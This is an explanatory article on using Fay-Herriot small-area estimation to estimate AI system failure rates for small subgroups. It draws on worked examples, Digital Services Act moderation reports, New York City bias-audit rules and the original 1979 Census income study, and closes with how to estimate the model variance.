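# Fay-Herriot estimation of AI failure rates for small subgroups from small audit samples

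## Why failure rates for small subgroups are hard to measure

Fay-Herriot estimation is a statistical method for estimating the same quantity in many groups when some of them have too little data for a reliable estimate of their own. Robert Fay and Roger Herriot, statisticians at the US Census Bureau, developed it in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places. Audits of AI systems have the same problem. An auditor has people check a sample of the system's outputs, then counts the failures, such as wrong transcriptions, harmful answers, or patients whom a risk score should have flagged but didn't. A few thousand checked cases give a fairly precise estimate of the overall failure rate, but they may include too few Latvian speakers to estimate how often the system fails for them.

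The overall failure rate can hide large differences between subgroups, which are sets of users or cases that share a language, a region or some demographic traits. Auditors therefore also want to measure the rate for each subgroup, which researchers call disaggregated evaluation. In one of the best-known examples, Gender Shades, Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial gender classifiers made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other groups.

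Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) show in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* how quickly subgroups shrink as attributes are combined. They used records of diabetes patients from 130 US hospitals to evaluate a model that predicts which patients will be back in hospital within 30 days, so that the hospital can offer them extra care. Their evaluation set has 5,000 patients, of whom 2,689 are women, 620 are women over 80, and only 6 are Hispanic women over 80. Two genders, four age bands and four racial or ethnic categories make 32 subgroups, of which 8 have fewer than 10 patients and nearly half have fewer than 25.

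### How the error grows as the sample shrinks

Write θ for a subgroup's true failure rate, the share of all its cases (checked or not) in which the system fails. The direct estimate, y, is the share of failures among the subgroup's own checked cases. If 3 of 25 checked cases are failures, y is 12%. Another sample of 25 would give a different y, and the sampling variance, D, measures how much y would vary from one such sample to the next. For a simple random sample of n cases,

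D = θ(1 − θ) / n.

The square root of D is the standard error, which is roughly how far a typical estimate falls from the true failure rate. It shrinks in proportion to the square root of n, so an auditor has to check four times as many cases to halve it. The following example applies this to the diabetes subgroups, assuming an invented failure rate of 10% in each.

| Subgroup | Checked cases | Standard error, in percentage points |
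|---|---|---|
| All patients | 5,000 | 0.4 |
| Women | 2,689 | 0.6 |
| Women over 80 | 620 | 1.2 |
| Hispanic women over 80 | 6 | 12.2 |

With six cases, the observed failure rate y can only be 0%, 17%, 33% and so on, so it is always more than six points away from the true 10%. The auditor will find no failures slightly more than half the time. This doesn't rule out a much higher failure rate, because even if the true rate were 30%, the auditor would find no failures in six cases about 12% of the time.

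Comparing subgroups is even harder because the measured gap includes the sampling errors of both. If two subgroups have 25 checked cases each and true failure rates of 10% and 20%, the true gap is ten percentage points, and the standard error of the measured gap is also ten points. The subgroup with the highest measured rate may also differ from the others only by chance. If an audit has eight subgroups of six cases each, all with a true failure rate of 10%, on average about four will show no failures and the other four will show failure rates of 17% or more.

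Some failure rates are even harder to measure because they use only part of the sample. In the diabetes example, the false negative rate is the share of readmitted patients whom the model failed to flag, so patients who weren't readmitted don't count towards it. If none of the six Hispanic women over 80 returned within 30 days, the subgroup has no false negative rate.

So far the trouble is all variance. An estimate can also be wrong on average, and its bias is the gap between its average over many repeated samples and the true value θ. Mean squared error combines the two kinds of trouble. It is the average squared distance between the estimate and θ, and it works out as

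mean squared error = variance + bias².

The direct estimate from a random sample has no bias, provided the checkers judge the cases correctly, so its mean squared error is D. Lack of bias is enough for a subgroup of 620, but it helps little for a subgroup of six, because an estimate that is right on average can still be far off in the one audit that is run.

Checking more cases makes an estimate more precise, but if the true failure rate is 10%, a standard error of two percentage points requires 225 cases. Hispanic women over 80 make up 6 of the 5,000 cases in the evaluation set, so an auditor sampling at random would have to check about 187,500 patients to find 225 of them. An auditor who can see patients' traits in advance can select the rare ones, but only if enough exist. Herlihy and colleagues drew their 5,000 cases from 73,988 hospital admissions. If the sample kept the groups' proportions,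 the full set has only about 90 admissions of Hispanic women over 80.

### Dropping small groups, or merging them

According to Herlihy and colleagues, evaluators tend to either exclude subgroups that are too small or merge them into a catch-all category such as "other".

When a report excludes small subgroups, readers cannot tell whether the system works for them or nobody measured it. The smallest subgroups are often minorities within minorities, and they may well be the reason someone asked for a breakdown. A cutoff of 25 cases would remove nearly half of the 32 subgroups from the diabetes audit.

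Merging keeps the cases but averages away the differences between them. Suppose "other" has 100 checked cases, of which 6 come from a subgroup where the system fails 40% of the time and 94 from subgroups where it fails 8% of the time. The merged rate will come out near 10%, and nobody will look twice. Even if the merged rate is bad, there is little to do about it, since a developer can't go out and collect better training data for "other". The category is also unstable. A subgroup that grows from 24 cases to 26 between two audits may move out of it, and the rate for "other" then changes although the system hasn't. (The diabetes data come with a merger of this kind already in them, as "other" is one of the four racial categories.)

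A milder form of merging is to report one trait at a time, with a rate for women and a rate for Hispanic patients but none for Hispanic women. These groups are large, so the figures are steady, but they can miss a failure that affects only Hispanic women. Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" for a similar problem, discrimination against Black women that neither race nor gender explains alone.

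### The legal demand for such figures

Regulators have begun to require breakdowns like these. The largest scheme is the European Union's Digital Services Act. Article 15 requires online platforms and other intermediaries, except most small firms, to report at least once a year on the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated content moderation. The duty also applies to AI developers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) with a set of completed reporting templates.

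Article 42 requires "very large online platforms", those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break the figures down by each of the member states' 24 official languages. The reporting template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) marks the language rows "Only for VLOPs" (very large online platforms), so smaller platforms have to report only overall figures. For demographic groups, providers should describe how errors vary between them "where possible".

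The first reports on the new template came out in February 2026 and covered the second half of 2025. A second round followed in August, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the first-round figures of eight platforms. Precision is the share of a moderation system's removals that were justified, and recall is the share of violating content that it caught.

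| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 24 languages |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 24 languages |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 22 languages |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | none |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | by country |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | by country |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 7 languages |
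| YouTube (user content) | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | by country |

Only Facebook and Instagram supplied what Article 42 requires. LinkedIn's entry is uncertain because Trujillo and colleagues elsewhere describe its figures as broken down by country. Snapchat explained that it does not generally track the language of content. The choice of failure rate also matters a great deal. Facebook's overall accuracy rounds to 100%, while its overall recall implies that the system missed nearly half of the violating content. Both can be true if violations are rare, but then recall for a small language has to be estimated from the few violating posts that somebody found and checked in that language.

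The template has a column for the value and a free-text column for context, but none for the number of checked cases or the margin of error. Staffing figures hint at how few cases may be checked in some languages. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), from the Danish government body Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, counts the human moderators listed in the same reports. Facebook and Instagram, which share their moderators, listed 2,961 who speak Spanish, three who speak Estonian, two who speak Latvian and one who speaks Maltese. Some of the Spanish speakers handle content from outside the EU, so these figures overstate the difference in staffing for EU content. If the people who check the automated decisions come from this pool, the Maltese error rate depends on what one person had time to read.

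New York City, by contrast, has a rule that deals with small groups explicitly. A local law forbids employers to use automated hiring tools that have not had a bias audit within the past year. The audit compares selection rates, or rates of scoring above the median, across sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them. These rates measure success rather than failure, but the arithmetic of small samples is the same. The auditor divides each category's rate by the highest rate of any category to get an impact ratio. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) lets the auditor leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) still requires the published summary to include that category's number of applicants and its rate, along with the auditor's reasons for the exclusion.

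That is better than silent omission, since readers can see that the group exists and how small it is. But the 2% cutoff is based on a group's share of the data, while sampling error depends on the number of people in the group. One of the rule's worked examples has 168 applicants, four of whom are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. They are 2.4% of the data, so the auditor must report an impact ratio for them. In the other example, the auditor may leave out 41 Native American or Alaska Native applicants because they are about 1.6% of a much larger pool, even though their group is about ten times as large as the first.

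The group of four can also distort the other categories' results, because each category's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest rate in the table. Three of the four men scored above the median, and their rate of 75% ties for the highest. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, the highest rate would have been 100%, and every other category's impact ratio would have been a quarter lower.

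### Borrowing from other groups

Cases from other subgroups can be evidence about a small subgroup's failure rate, but dropping the subgroup, merging it and publishing its raw figure all treat its own cases as the only evidence. The evaluation set has six Hispanic women over 80, along with 614 other women over 80 and Hispanic patients of other ages. If the model fails for these people at broadly similar rates, the other patients' cases help to estimate the rate for the six.

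Suppose the true failure rate is 16% for Hispanic women over 80 and 10% for women over 80 as a whole. An auditor who estimates the subgroup's rate from its six cases will typically be off by about 15 points. Using the rate for all 620 women instead is much more accurate, with a typical error of about 6 points, nearly all of it bias. The two approaches would be about equally accurate with around 36 checked cases from the subgroup, and with more than that, the subgroup's own rate would be the better estimate.

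It makes sense to combine a subgroup's own data with data from other groups, relying more on the other groups when the subgroup has few cases and more on its own data as cases accumulate. The Fay-Herriot model does this with a weighted average, and it can use data from several other groups at once. Herlihy and colleagues, whose method differs but starts from the same idea, pool data across subgroups that share a trait such as age, and add other facts about each subgroup, such as how often its patients had been in hospital the year before.

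Borrowing from other groups helps only to the extent that the groups are alike, or differ in ways that the known facts can predict. The model might do badly for Hispanic women over 80 for a reason that applies to no one else, such as a gap in how hospitals record their histories. No other group's data would show this problem, and borrowing would pull the estimate towards a more typical rate, making the problem look smaller than it is.

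## How the Fay-Herriot model combines a subgroup's own data with a regression

The Fay-Herriot model has two equations. The first describes how far a subgroup's measured failure rate is likely to be from its true rate, given the few cases the auditor has checked. The second describes how far the true rate is likely to be from a regression prediction. The relative size of these two gaps determines how much weight the measured rate and the prediction each get when they are averaged.

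### The two equations

For each subgroup,

y = θ + e, with e ~ N(0, D)

θ = x′β + u, with u ~ N(0, A).

As before, y is the direct estimate and θ is the true failure rate. The sampling error, e, depends on which cases the auditor happened to check. N(0, D) is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean zero and variance D.

The second equation describes the true rates. Here x is a list of covariates, facts that the auditor knows about every subgroup, such as how much of the system's training data was in a given language, and β is the matching list of regression coefficients. The auditor multiplies each covariate by its coefficient and adds up the results to get x′β. This is the regression estimate, the failure rate predicted from the covariates alone. The last term, u, is the subgroup's true rate minus that prediction, and its variance is A.

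Drawing a new sample would change e, and checking more cases makes e smaller. Neither affects u, because u is a real peculiarity of the subgroup. For example, the system may handle one dialect badly for a reason that none of the covariates captures.

Each subgroup has its own y, θ, D and x, but all subgroups share β and A. The auditor fits β to the direct estimates of all the subgroups, so cases from one subgroup help to predict the rate of another. The fit weights each subgroup in proportion to 1/(A + D). Larger samples therefore get more weight, but only up to a limit, because even a perfectly measured subgroup can have a u far from zero.

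Substituting one equation into the other gives y = x′β + u + e. The direct estimates scatter around the regression with variance A + D, but the estimates alone don't show how much of that scatter comes from real differences between subgroups (A) and how much from sampling error (D). *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (Datta and Ghosh, 2012) describes the usual solution, which is to supply D from outside and treat it as known. An auditor with a simple random sample might use the earlier formula, θ(1 − θ)/n, with a reasonable guess for θ, although this becomes unreliable when failures are rare. The estimate of A then comes from the scatter that D doesn't account for.

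A normal distribution is only an approximation for a failure rate, which can't fall below zero. *Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation* (2026) reports that statisticians have still used the model successfully for yes-or-no outcomes in many applications.

### Why the weight is A / (A + D)

Suppose for the moment that the auditor knows β and A. She wants to average the direct estimate and the regression estimate, with weight w on the direct estimate and 1 − w on the regression. The error of the average is

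wy + (1 − w)x′β − θ = we − (1 − w)u.

To get its mean squared error, square the right-hand side and average. The model assumes that e and u are independent and have mean zero, so the product of the two averages out to zero, leaving

mean squared error = w²D + (1 − w)²A.

A high w lets in sampling error, and a low w lets in the error of the regression. Writing γ for A/(A + D) and rearranging gives

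mean squared error = (A + D)(w − γ)² + γD.

Only the first term depends on w. It can't be negative, and it is zero when w = γ. The best weight on the direct estimate is therefore γ, and the Fay-Herriot estimate is

γy + (1 − γ)x′β, with γ = A / (A + D).

This argument uses only means, variances and independence, so it doesn't assume normal distributions. Datta and Ghosh prove a version for subgroups with equal sampling variances in which the auditor also has to estimate β. In their version, the combination has the smallest mean squared error of any linear unbiased estimate and, if the errors are normal, of any unbiased estimate. "Unbiased" has a weaker meaning here than it had for the direct estimate. The errors average to zero over many subgroups, some with true rates above the regression and some below, but the estimate for any particular subgroup is biased towards the regression.

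With the best weight, the remaining error is γD. Rao (2003), in *Some New Developments in Small Area Estimation*, compares this with D, the mean squared error of the direct estimate, and the ratio between them is simply γ. A subgroup with γ = 0.2 has a fifth of the mean squared error it would have had on its own. The remaining error is also smaller than A, the mean squared error of the regression alone, so the combination beats both of its ingredients. (In a real audit, errors in the estimates of β and A eat up some of the gain.)

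The rearranged formula also shows that a slightly wrong weight does little harm but a badly wrong one can do a lot, because the penalty grows with the square of the error in the weight.

### An invented audit

In this invented example, an auditor checks an AI system's answers in many languages, and the regression estimate for one language is 8%. The model variance A is 0.0004, whose square root is 0.02, so true failure rates typically differ from the regression estimates by about two percentage points. The auditor treats the sampling variance as known and calculates it from the regression estimate as D = 0.08 × 0.92/n.

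She has checked 40 cases in this language and found 6 failures, a direct estimate of 15%. D is 0.00184, more than four times A, so

γ = 0.0004 / (0.0004 + 0.00184) = 0.18,

and the Fay-Herriot estimate is 0.18 × 15% + 0.82 × 8%, or 9.3%. The table shows what would happen with other sample sizes. The "typical errors" are the square roots of D and of γD, in percentage points.

| Checked cases | Failures | Direct estimate | γ | Fay-Herriot estimate | Typical error, direct | Typical error, Fay-Herriot |
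|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | none | 0 | 8.0% | – | 2.0 |
| 6 | 1 | 16.7% | 0.03 | 8.3% | 11.1 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 6 | 15.0% | 0.18 | 9.3% | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 400 | 48 | 12.0% | 0.68 | 10.7% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 4,000 | 480 | 12.0% | 0.96 | 11.8% | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With these numbers, γ equals n/(n + 184), so the regression has the same influence as 184 extra checked cases with a failure rate of exactly 8%, or 14.72 failures. Adding these to the real cases gives 20.72 failures in 224 cases, which is 9.25%, the same answer as before. The language's own data get more weight than the regression only once the auditor has checked more than 184 cases.

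At 40 cases, the combined estimate is far more accurate than the direct one but only slightly more accurate than the regression alone. Its typical error is 1.8 points, compared with 2.0 for the regression. Nearly all of its accuracy comes from the data on other languages, and it also depends on A being as small as the auditor believes. If true rates typically differed from the regression by five points instead of two, the same 6 failures in 40 would give an estimate of 12.0%.

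### Large samples, small samples and none

As a subgroup's sample grows, D shrinks towards zero and γ approaches 1, so the estimate converges on the subgroup's own rate, however bad the regression is. But the subgroups that need the model have small samples, so they get little of this protection against a bad regression.

With a tiny sample, by contrast, the estimate stays close to the regression prediction, because the sample provides almost no information about the failure rate. In the invented audit, a language with six checked cases would get an estimate of 7.7% if none of them failed and 8.3% if one did, while the direct estimate would rise from 0% to 16.7%.

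A subgroup with no checked cases has no direct estimate, but it still has covariates. Rao and Molina, in *Small Area Estimation Methods, Applications and Practical Demonstration*, use the regression estimate alone for such groups. These groups are common in official statistics. For example, the US government needs estimates of the number of poor schoolchildren in every county, but Rao notes that the national survey behind those figures has no sample in many counties. An auditor who uses the regression estimate alone for an unchecked language should label it as a prediction, because nobody has observed the system succeed or fail in that language.

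The remaining limit is A = 0, which means that the covariates explain every real difference between subgroups. Then γ is zero for every subgroup, whatever its sample size. Even the language with 480 failures in 4,000 cases would get the regression's 8%, and its own data would affect the estimate only through the regression coefficients. Hardly anyone would believe that the covariates explain every difference in a real AI system. But when there are few subgroups, the estimate of A can be zero by chance, and the formula then gives every subgroup its regression prediction.

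### Subgroups that really are unusual

The weight γ depends on A and D but not on y. Two languages with 40 checked cases each, one with 4 failures and one with 20, are pulled the same fraction of the way to their regression estimates. *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* (2026) identifies this as a defining feature of the model, which cannot distinguish a truly unusual group from one with a noisy sample. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) similarly criticizes the use of a single variance to control how strongly every group is pulled in.

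This is a serious weakness for an audit. Suppose the true failure rate in one of the languages with 40 cases is 20%, while the regression predicts 8%. Over repeated samples, the direct estimate would average 20%, and the Fay-Herriot estimate would average about 10%.

For a subgroup with a given u, the direct estimate has a smaller mean squared error than the combined estimate when u² is greater than 2A + D. With 40 cases in the invented audit, this happens when the true rate is more than 5.1 points from the regression. If the model is right, only about one subgroup in a hundred is that far from it, so combining the two estimates looks like an excellent choice on average. If AI failures tend to be concentrated in a few badly served groups, the bell curve assumed for u is wrong and the share could be much larger.

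### From the James-Stein estimator to incomes in small places

The model grew out of a surprising result that Charles Stein proved in 1956 about estimating several averages at once, each from its own normally distributed measurement. With three or more averages, one can always get a smaller expected total of squared errors by shrinking the measurements towards a chosen value than by reporting them as they stand. This holds whatever the true averages are, even if they are unrelated to one another.

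Shrinking helps because direct estimates are more spread out than the true rates. If the true rates have variance A and sampling error adds variance D, the direct estimates have variance A + D, so the highest estimates tend to be too high and the lowest too low. Shrinking removes some of this extra spread, which appeared in the earlier example even though all eight small groups had the same true rate.

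Stein and Willard James published a practical formula in 1961. Datta and Ghosh show how it fits with the Fay-Herriot estimate. Suppose that all m subgroups have the same sampling variance D and that the regression has p coefficients. Add up the squared gaps between the direct estimates and the fitted regression, and call the sum S. The James-Stein weight on the regression is

(m − p − 2)D / S.

On average S equals (m − p)(A + D), so the formula estimates D/(A + D), which is 1 − γ. If the direct estimates scatter much more widely than sampling error would explain, S is large and the regression gets little weight. The auditor doesn't have to know A beforehand, because it can be estimated from the scatter. The formula requires m to be greater than p + 2, so it can't be used with few subgroups and many covariates.

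Early versions of the method shrank each group's estimate towards a guessed value or the overall average. Statisticians then replaced the average with a regression prediction, but still assumed that every group had the same sampling variance. Fay and Herriot allowed a different sampling variance D for each group, which made the method usable on real surveys, where one place may have 50 respondents and another 5,000.

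Datta and Ghosh remark that the 1979 extension doesn't necessarily keep Stein's exact guarantee, which holds even when the second equation is false. *Dominance properties of constrained Bayes and empirical Bayes estimators* (2013) gives a more favorable assessment, attributing the improvement over direct estimates to Stein's effect when there are three or more groups. In either case, the improvement is in the total error over all groups. Some individual groups will get worse estimates than their own data alone would have given, and an auditor can't tell from the data which ones.

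### The 1979 study

Fay and Herriot developed their model to estimate income per person in small places. Under a 1972 law, the US government distributed billions of dollars a year to states and local governments, using a formula that required this figure for each area. The 1970 census had asked only a 20% sample about income, so places with fewer than 1,000 people had few answers to average.

As Rao and Molina describe, the direct estimate y was the logarithm of a place's income per person, and its sampling variance was D = 9/N, where N was the place's population. For a place with 100 residents, this gives a standard error of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale, or roughly a 30% error in income per person. With 200 residents, D is 0.045. If A is also 0.045, the direct estimate and the regression prediction get equal weight, and the combined estimate is about as accurate as a direct estimate for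 a place with 400 residents.

For covariates, Fay and Herriot started with the average income of the surrounding county. They then tried adding the value of housing and the average income reported on 1969 tax returns, each for both the place and its county. The test of a covariate is how much it reduces A, the real variation that the regression leaves unexplained. These are the estimates of A for four of the nine states in Rao and Molina's account:

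| State | County income only | With housing values | With tax returns | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| Missouri | 0.061 | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.017 |
| North Dakota | 0.072 | 0.081 | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| South Dakota | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.014 | – |

In South Dakota, housing values did not reduce A, but tax returns cut it by about nine-tenths. For a place of 200 people there, this lowers the weight on the direct estimate from 0.75 to 0.24 and the typical error, by the γD formula, from about 18% to 10%. The direct estimate alone has a typical error of 21%, so shrinking towards a poor regression barely helped, and most of the gain came from a covariate that tracked income closely.

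Covariates also let the model pull a subgroup's estimate towards the rate expected for similar subgroups. Without them, it pulls every estimate towards the same overall average, which understates failure rates for the subgroups that the system serves worst. If the covariates in the invented audit had predicted 14% instead of 8%, the same 6 failures in 40 would have given an estimate of about 14%. The relationship between the covariates and the failure rate doesn't have to be linear. *Inferential Issues in Model-based Small Area Estimation* (2026) covers versions that replace the linear regression with random forests, which average many decision trees.

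A is estimated within the model, so low values don't independently confirm that the model is accurate. Special censuses in 1973 provided an independent check by counting everyone in a random sample of small places and asking about their 1972 income. Fay and Herriot updated their 1970 figures to 1972 and compared them with the special-census results. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the special-census figure.

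| Population | Places | Direct estimate | Fay-Herriot estimate | County average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 17 | 28.6% | 22.0% | 31.6% |
| 500 to 999 | 7 | 19.1% | 15.6% | 19.3% |

The combined estimates had the smallest average error in both groups. They were more accurate than the direct estimates in 15 of the 24 places and less accurate in the other nine. In one place, the direct estimate was off by 53.6% and the combined estimate by 10.5%. In another, the direct estimate was off by 60.7% and the combined estimate by 78.7%. The county average there was off by almost 100%, so it seems that the place was very unlike its surroundings and that the model moved its estimate the wrong way. This happened even though Fay and Herriot used a "compromise" version of the estimator, which limits how far the result can move from a place's direct estimate.

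The test covered only twenty-four places, and it treated incomes from the special censuses as the true values. The special censuses left missing incomes blank, while the 1970 census had filled them in with estimates. Rao and Molina think this made the special census incomes too low, and the combined estimates were consistently higher than those incomes. Some of the measured error therefore comes from the special censuses. Still, all three methods were compared with the same special census incomes, and the Census Bureau was convinced enough to adopt the new method for its income figures.

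The Census Bureau later used a Fay-Herriot model to estimate the number of poor schoolchildren in each county, and these estimates guided the allocation of more than $7 billion in federal funds in 1997–98. Rao and Molina report that, when checked against the 1990 census, the model's estimates had an average error of 16.4% across counties, compared with about 26% for each of two simpler methods that carried forward the pattern of the 1980 census. This is good evidence that the model is more accurate than methods relying on old data, but the check did not compare it with direct estimates.

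The application closest to an AI audit may be Dick's estimate of how many people the 1991 Canadian census failed to count. A follow-up survey supplied direct estimates for 96 combinations of province, age and sex, and Dick used a Fay-Herriot model to combine them with a regression. An auditor has nearly the same problem, except that the errors are made by an AI system and measured by human checkers rather than a follow-up survey.

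The US Bureau of Labor Statistics still uses an extended version of the model to produce monthly employment estimates for combinations of industry and place. *Simulation-based Calibration of Uncertainty Intervals under Approximate Bayesian Estimation* (Savitsky and Gershunskaya, 2024) describes this version and notes that readers of Bayesian textbooks may know the basic model as the "eight schools" example.

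### Group totals or individual cases

Fay-Herriot is an "area-level" model, which takes one row of data per subgroup, with a direct estimate, a sampling variance and some covariates. The alternative is a "unit-level" model, which models each checked case separately. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* traces unit-level models to work by Battese, Harter and Fuller in 1988.

For failures, a case-level model could look like this. Let p be the probability that a particular case fails. Then

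log(p / (1 − p)) = x′β + u,

where x now describes the individual case, and u is again shared by everyone in the subgroup. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of failure, which keeps p between 0 and 1. Rao gives this as the standard extension for yes-or-no outcomes.

An auditor who has the individual records can benefit a good deal from a case-level model. If the system fails more often on long questions, and the Latvian sample happens to contain many of them, the model can correct for it. A group-level model can't make this correction because it uses only the sample's overall failure rate. The case-level model also works directly with failures and successes, so the auditor doesn't have to supply D as if it were known.

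A case-level model needs more data. To correct for question length, it needs the length of each checked question and the mix of lengths among all Latvian questions, checked or not. Rao also warns that if some cases were more likely to be selected than others, the basic case-level estimate may not converge on the true rate as the sample grows. The Fay-Herriot estimate does converge, as long as the direct estimate that goes into it accounts for the unequal selection.

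Analysts often have no choice but to use group-level data. Yoshimori and Lahiri (2014), in *A second-order efficient empirical Bayes confidence interval*, observe that confidentiality may leave an analyst with only group totals, and that the Fay-Herriot model suits this situation because it doesn't require individual records. They add that some analysts prefer it even when they have those records, because it simplifies the modelling. In AI audits, the records may be private conversations or medical files that can't leave the company or the hospital. The company could still give an outside auditor a table of the number of cases checked and failures found in each language. For a simple random sample, those counts are enough to calculate y and an approximate D, and the auditor can often collect covariates from elsewhere.

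The sampling variance D can't be estimated from a failure rate without the number of checked cases. An outsider could fit a Fay-Herriot model to New York City's hiring-tool summaries, which include these counts, although a single audit has few categories for the regression. Facebook's and Instagram's moderation reports cover 24 languages, which is enough for a regression, but unless the platforms disclose the case counts, outsiders can't calculate how much weight to give the Maltese figure.

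## How much subgroups differ, and how uncertain each combined estimate is

The calculations so far treated the regression coefficients β and the model variance A as known. In practice, an auditor has to estimate both from the same direct estimates. Each depends on the other, because the weight each subgroup gets in the regression depends on A, and estimating A requires knowing how far the subgroups differ from the regression's predictions.

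### Fitting β and A together

For any given A, weighted least squares supplies β. It picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of (y − x′β)²/(A + D) over all subgroups, and the solution is

β = [Σ xx′/(A + D)]⁻¹ Σ xy/(A + D),

where Σ means a sum over subgroups. If the only covariate is a constant, β is simply a weighted average of the direct estimates.

To find A, Fay and Herriot compared the scatter they observed with the scatter they expected. The gap y − x′β has variance A + D, so its square divided by A + D is 1 on average. Over m subgroups the sum would average m if β were known. Fitting p coefficients pulls the regression towards the data and lowers the average to m − p. The estimate of A is therefore the value that solves

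Σ (y − x′β)² / (A + D) = m − p.

As Datta and Ghosh explain, the sum on the left-hand side never rises as A increases, which makes A easy to search for. The computer guesses A, fits β and calculates the sum. If the sum is above m − p, the direct estimates vary more than the guessed A accounts for, so the computer raises A. If the sum is below m − p, it lowers A. It then refits β with the new weights and repeats these steps until A and β stop changing noticeably.

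Suppose an auditor has checked six languages and has no covariate except a constant, so m − p is 5 and the sum should equal 5. She uses the same sampling variances as in the invented audit, 0.0736/n. With A = 0, β is 7.7% and the sum is 9.1, which is too high. With A = 0.0004, β is 7.9% and the sum is 5.6. With A = 0.0006, the sum is 4.9, which is slightly too low. The estimate of A is therefore about 0.00056, so true rates typically differ from the prediction by 2.4 percentage points.

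| Language | Checked cases | Failures | Direct estimate | γ | Fay-Herriot estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 6 | 15.0% | 0.23 | 9.6% |
| 2 | 40 | 2 | 5.0% | 0.23 | 7.2% |
| 3 | 100 | 11 | 11.0% | 0.43 | 9.3% |
| 4 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 0.43 | 6.2% |
| 5 | 400 | 36 | 9.0% | 0.75 | 8.7% |
| 6 | 400 | 24 | 6.0% | 0.75 | 6.5% |

An alternative is maximum likelihood, which picks the β and A that make the observed direct estimates most probable. But the fitted regression always lies closer to the data than the true one does, so the leftover scatter looks too small. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) corrects for having used the same data to fit the coefficients. Sikov and Cerda-Hernández (2022), in *Estimating the prevalence of anemia rates among children under five*, recommend REML for small samples for this reason.

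The difference is easiest to see when every subgroup has the same D. With S again standing for the sum of squared gaps, maximum likelihood estimates A as S/m − D, and REML as S/(m − p) − D, which is also what the moment equation gives. Take ten languages with 40 checked cases each, a true A of 0.0004 as in the invented audit, and two coefficients. S/m then averages 0.00179, which is below the sampling variance of 0.00184, so more often than not maximum likelihood would find no real differences between the languages at all. (When sample sizes differ, REML and the moment equation part ways, because REML gives relatively more weight to the subgroups with large samples.)

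### When the estimate of A is zero

REML and the moment equation also fail in this way, but less often. If the direct estimates happen to vary less than expected from sampling error alone, no positive A solves the equation, and the convention is to set A to zero.

A small change in the counts can reduce the estimate of A to zero. If the auditor of the six languages had found 4 failures instead of 6 in language 1, and 8 instead of 11 in language 3, the sum at A = 0 would have been 4.7, which is below 5. Her estimate of A would have dropped from 0.00056 to zero, and γ would have been zero for every language. All six languages would have received the same estimate of 7.2%, including language 5, where she found 36 failures in 400 cases, or 9%.

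With ten languages, 40 cases each and two coefficients, REML has about a 42% chance of estimating A as zero, even though its true value is 0.0004. With 100 languages, the chance is still about 10%. *Comparison of some positive variance estimators for the Fay-Herriot small area model* (Rubin-Bleuer and You, 2016) reports similar figures from simulations with unequal sampling variances. In those simulations, A ranged from 0.06 to 0.3 times the sampling variance, which includes the invented audit at 40 cases per language. REML estimated A as zero in 43% of runs with 15 groups, 29% with 45 and 16% with 100.

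Maximum likelihood can estimate A as zero with real data too. Saegusa, Sugasawa and Lahiri (2020), in *Parametric Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for the Multivariate Fay-Herriot Model*, fitted the model to family incomes in the 50 US states and the District of Columbia, separately for each year from 1981 to 1988. The estimate of A was zero in three of the eight years. It is hard to believe that the covariates explained every difference between states in 1982 and 1983 but not in 1984. The problem went away when they modeled the incomes of three-, four- and five-person families jointly, which gave them more data on how states differ. An auditor who measures several related kinds of failure could also model them jointly.

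Another remedy, proposed by Li and Lahiri (2010) in *An adjusted maximum likelihood method for solving small area estimation problems*, is to multiply the likelihood by A before maximizing it. The product is zero at A = 0, so the maximum must be at a positive value of A. Yoshimori and Lahiri later proposed a gentler adjustment. Halbmeier, Kreutzmann and colleagues (2019), in *The fayherriot command for estimating small-area indicators*, provide a Stata command that offers both adjustments but uses REML by default.

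The price is bias. This table gives the average estimate of A in Rubin-Bleuer and You's simulations, where the true value was 1.

| Method | All runs, 15 groups | All runs, 100 groups | Runs where REML gave zero, 15 groups | Runs where REML gave zero, 100 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REML | 1.48 | 1.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Li and Lahiri's adjustment | 2.80 | 1.49 | 1.80 | 0.63 |
| Yoshimori and Lahiri's adjustment of REML | 1.66 | 1.08 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
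| REML, but Li and Lahiri's if REML gives zero | 2.28 | 1.17 | 1.80 | 0.63 |

REML's average is too high because estimates that would fall below zero are raised to zero, while high estimates are left unchanged. The gentler adjustment barely helps in the runs where REML fails, because with an estimate as small as 0.02 the combined estimates will hardly differ from the regression. Li and Lahiri's adjustment does help, but it nearly triples A when there are 15 groups. Rubin-Bleuer and You propose the last method in the table, which keeps the REML estimate unless REML fails.

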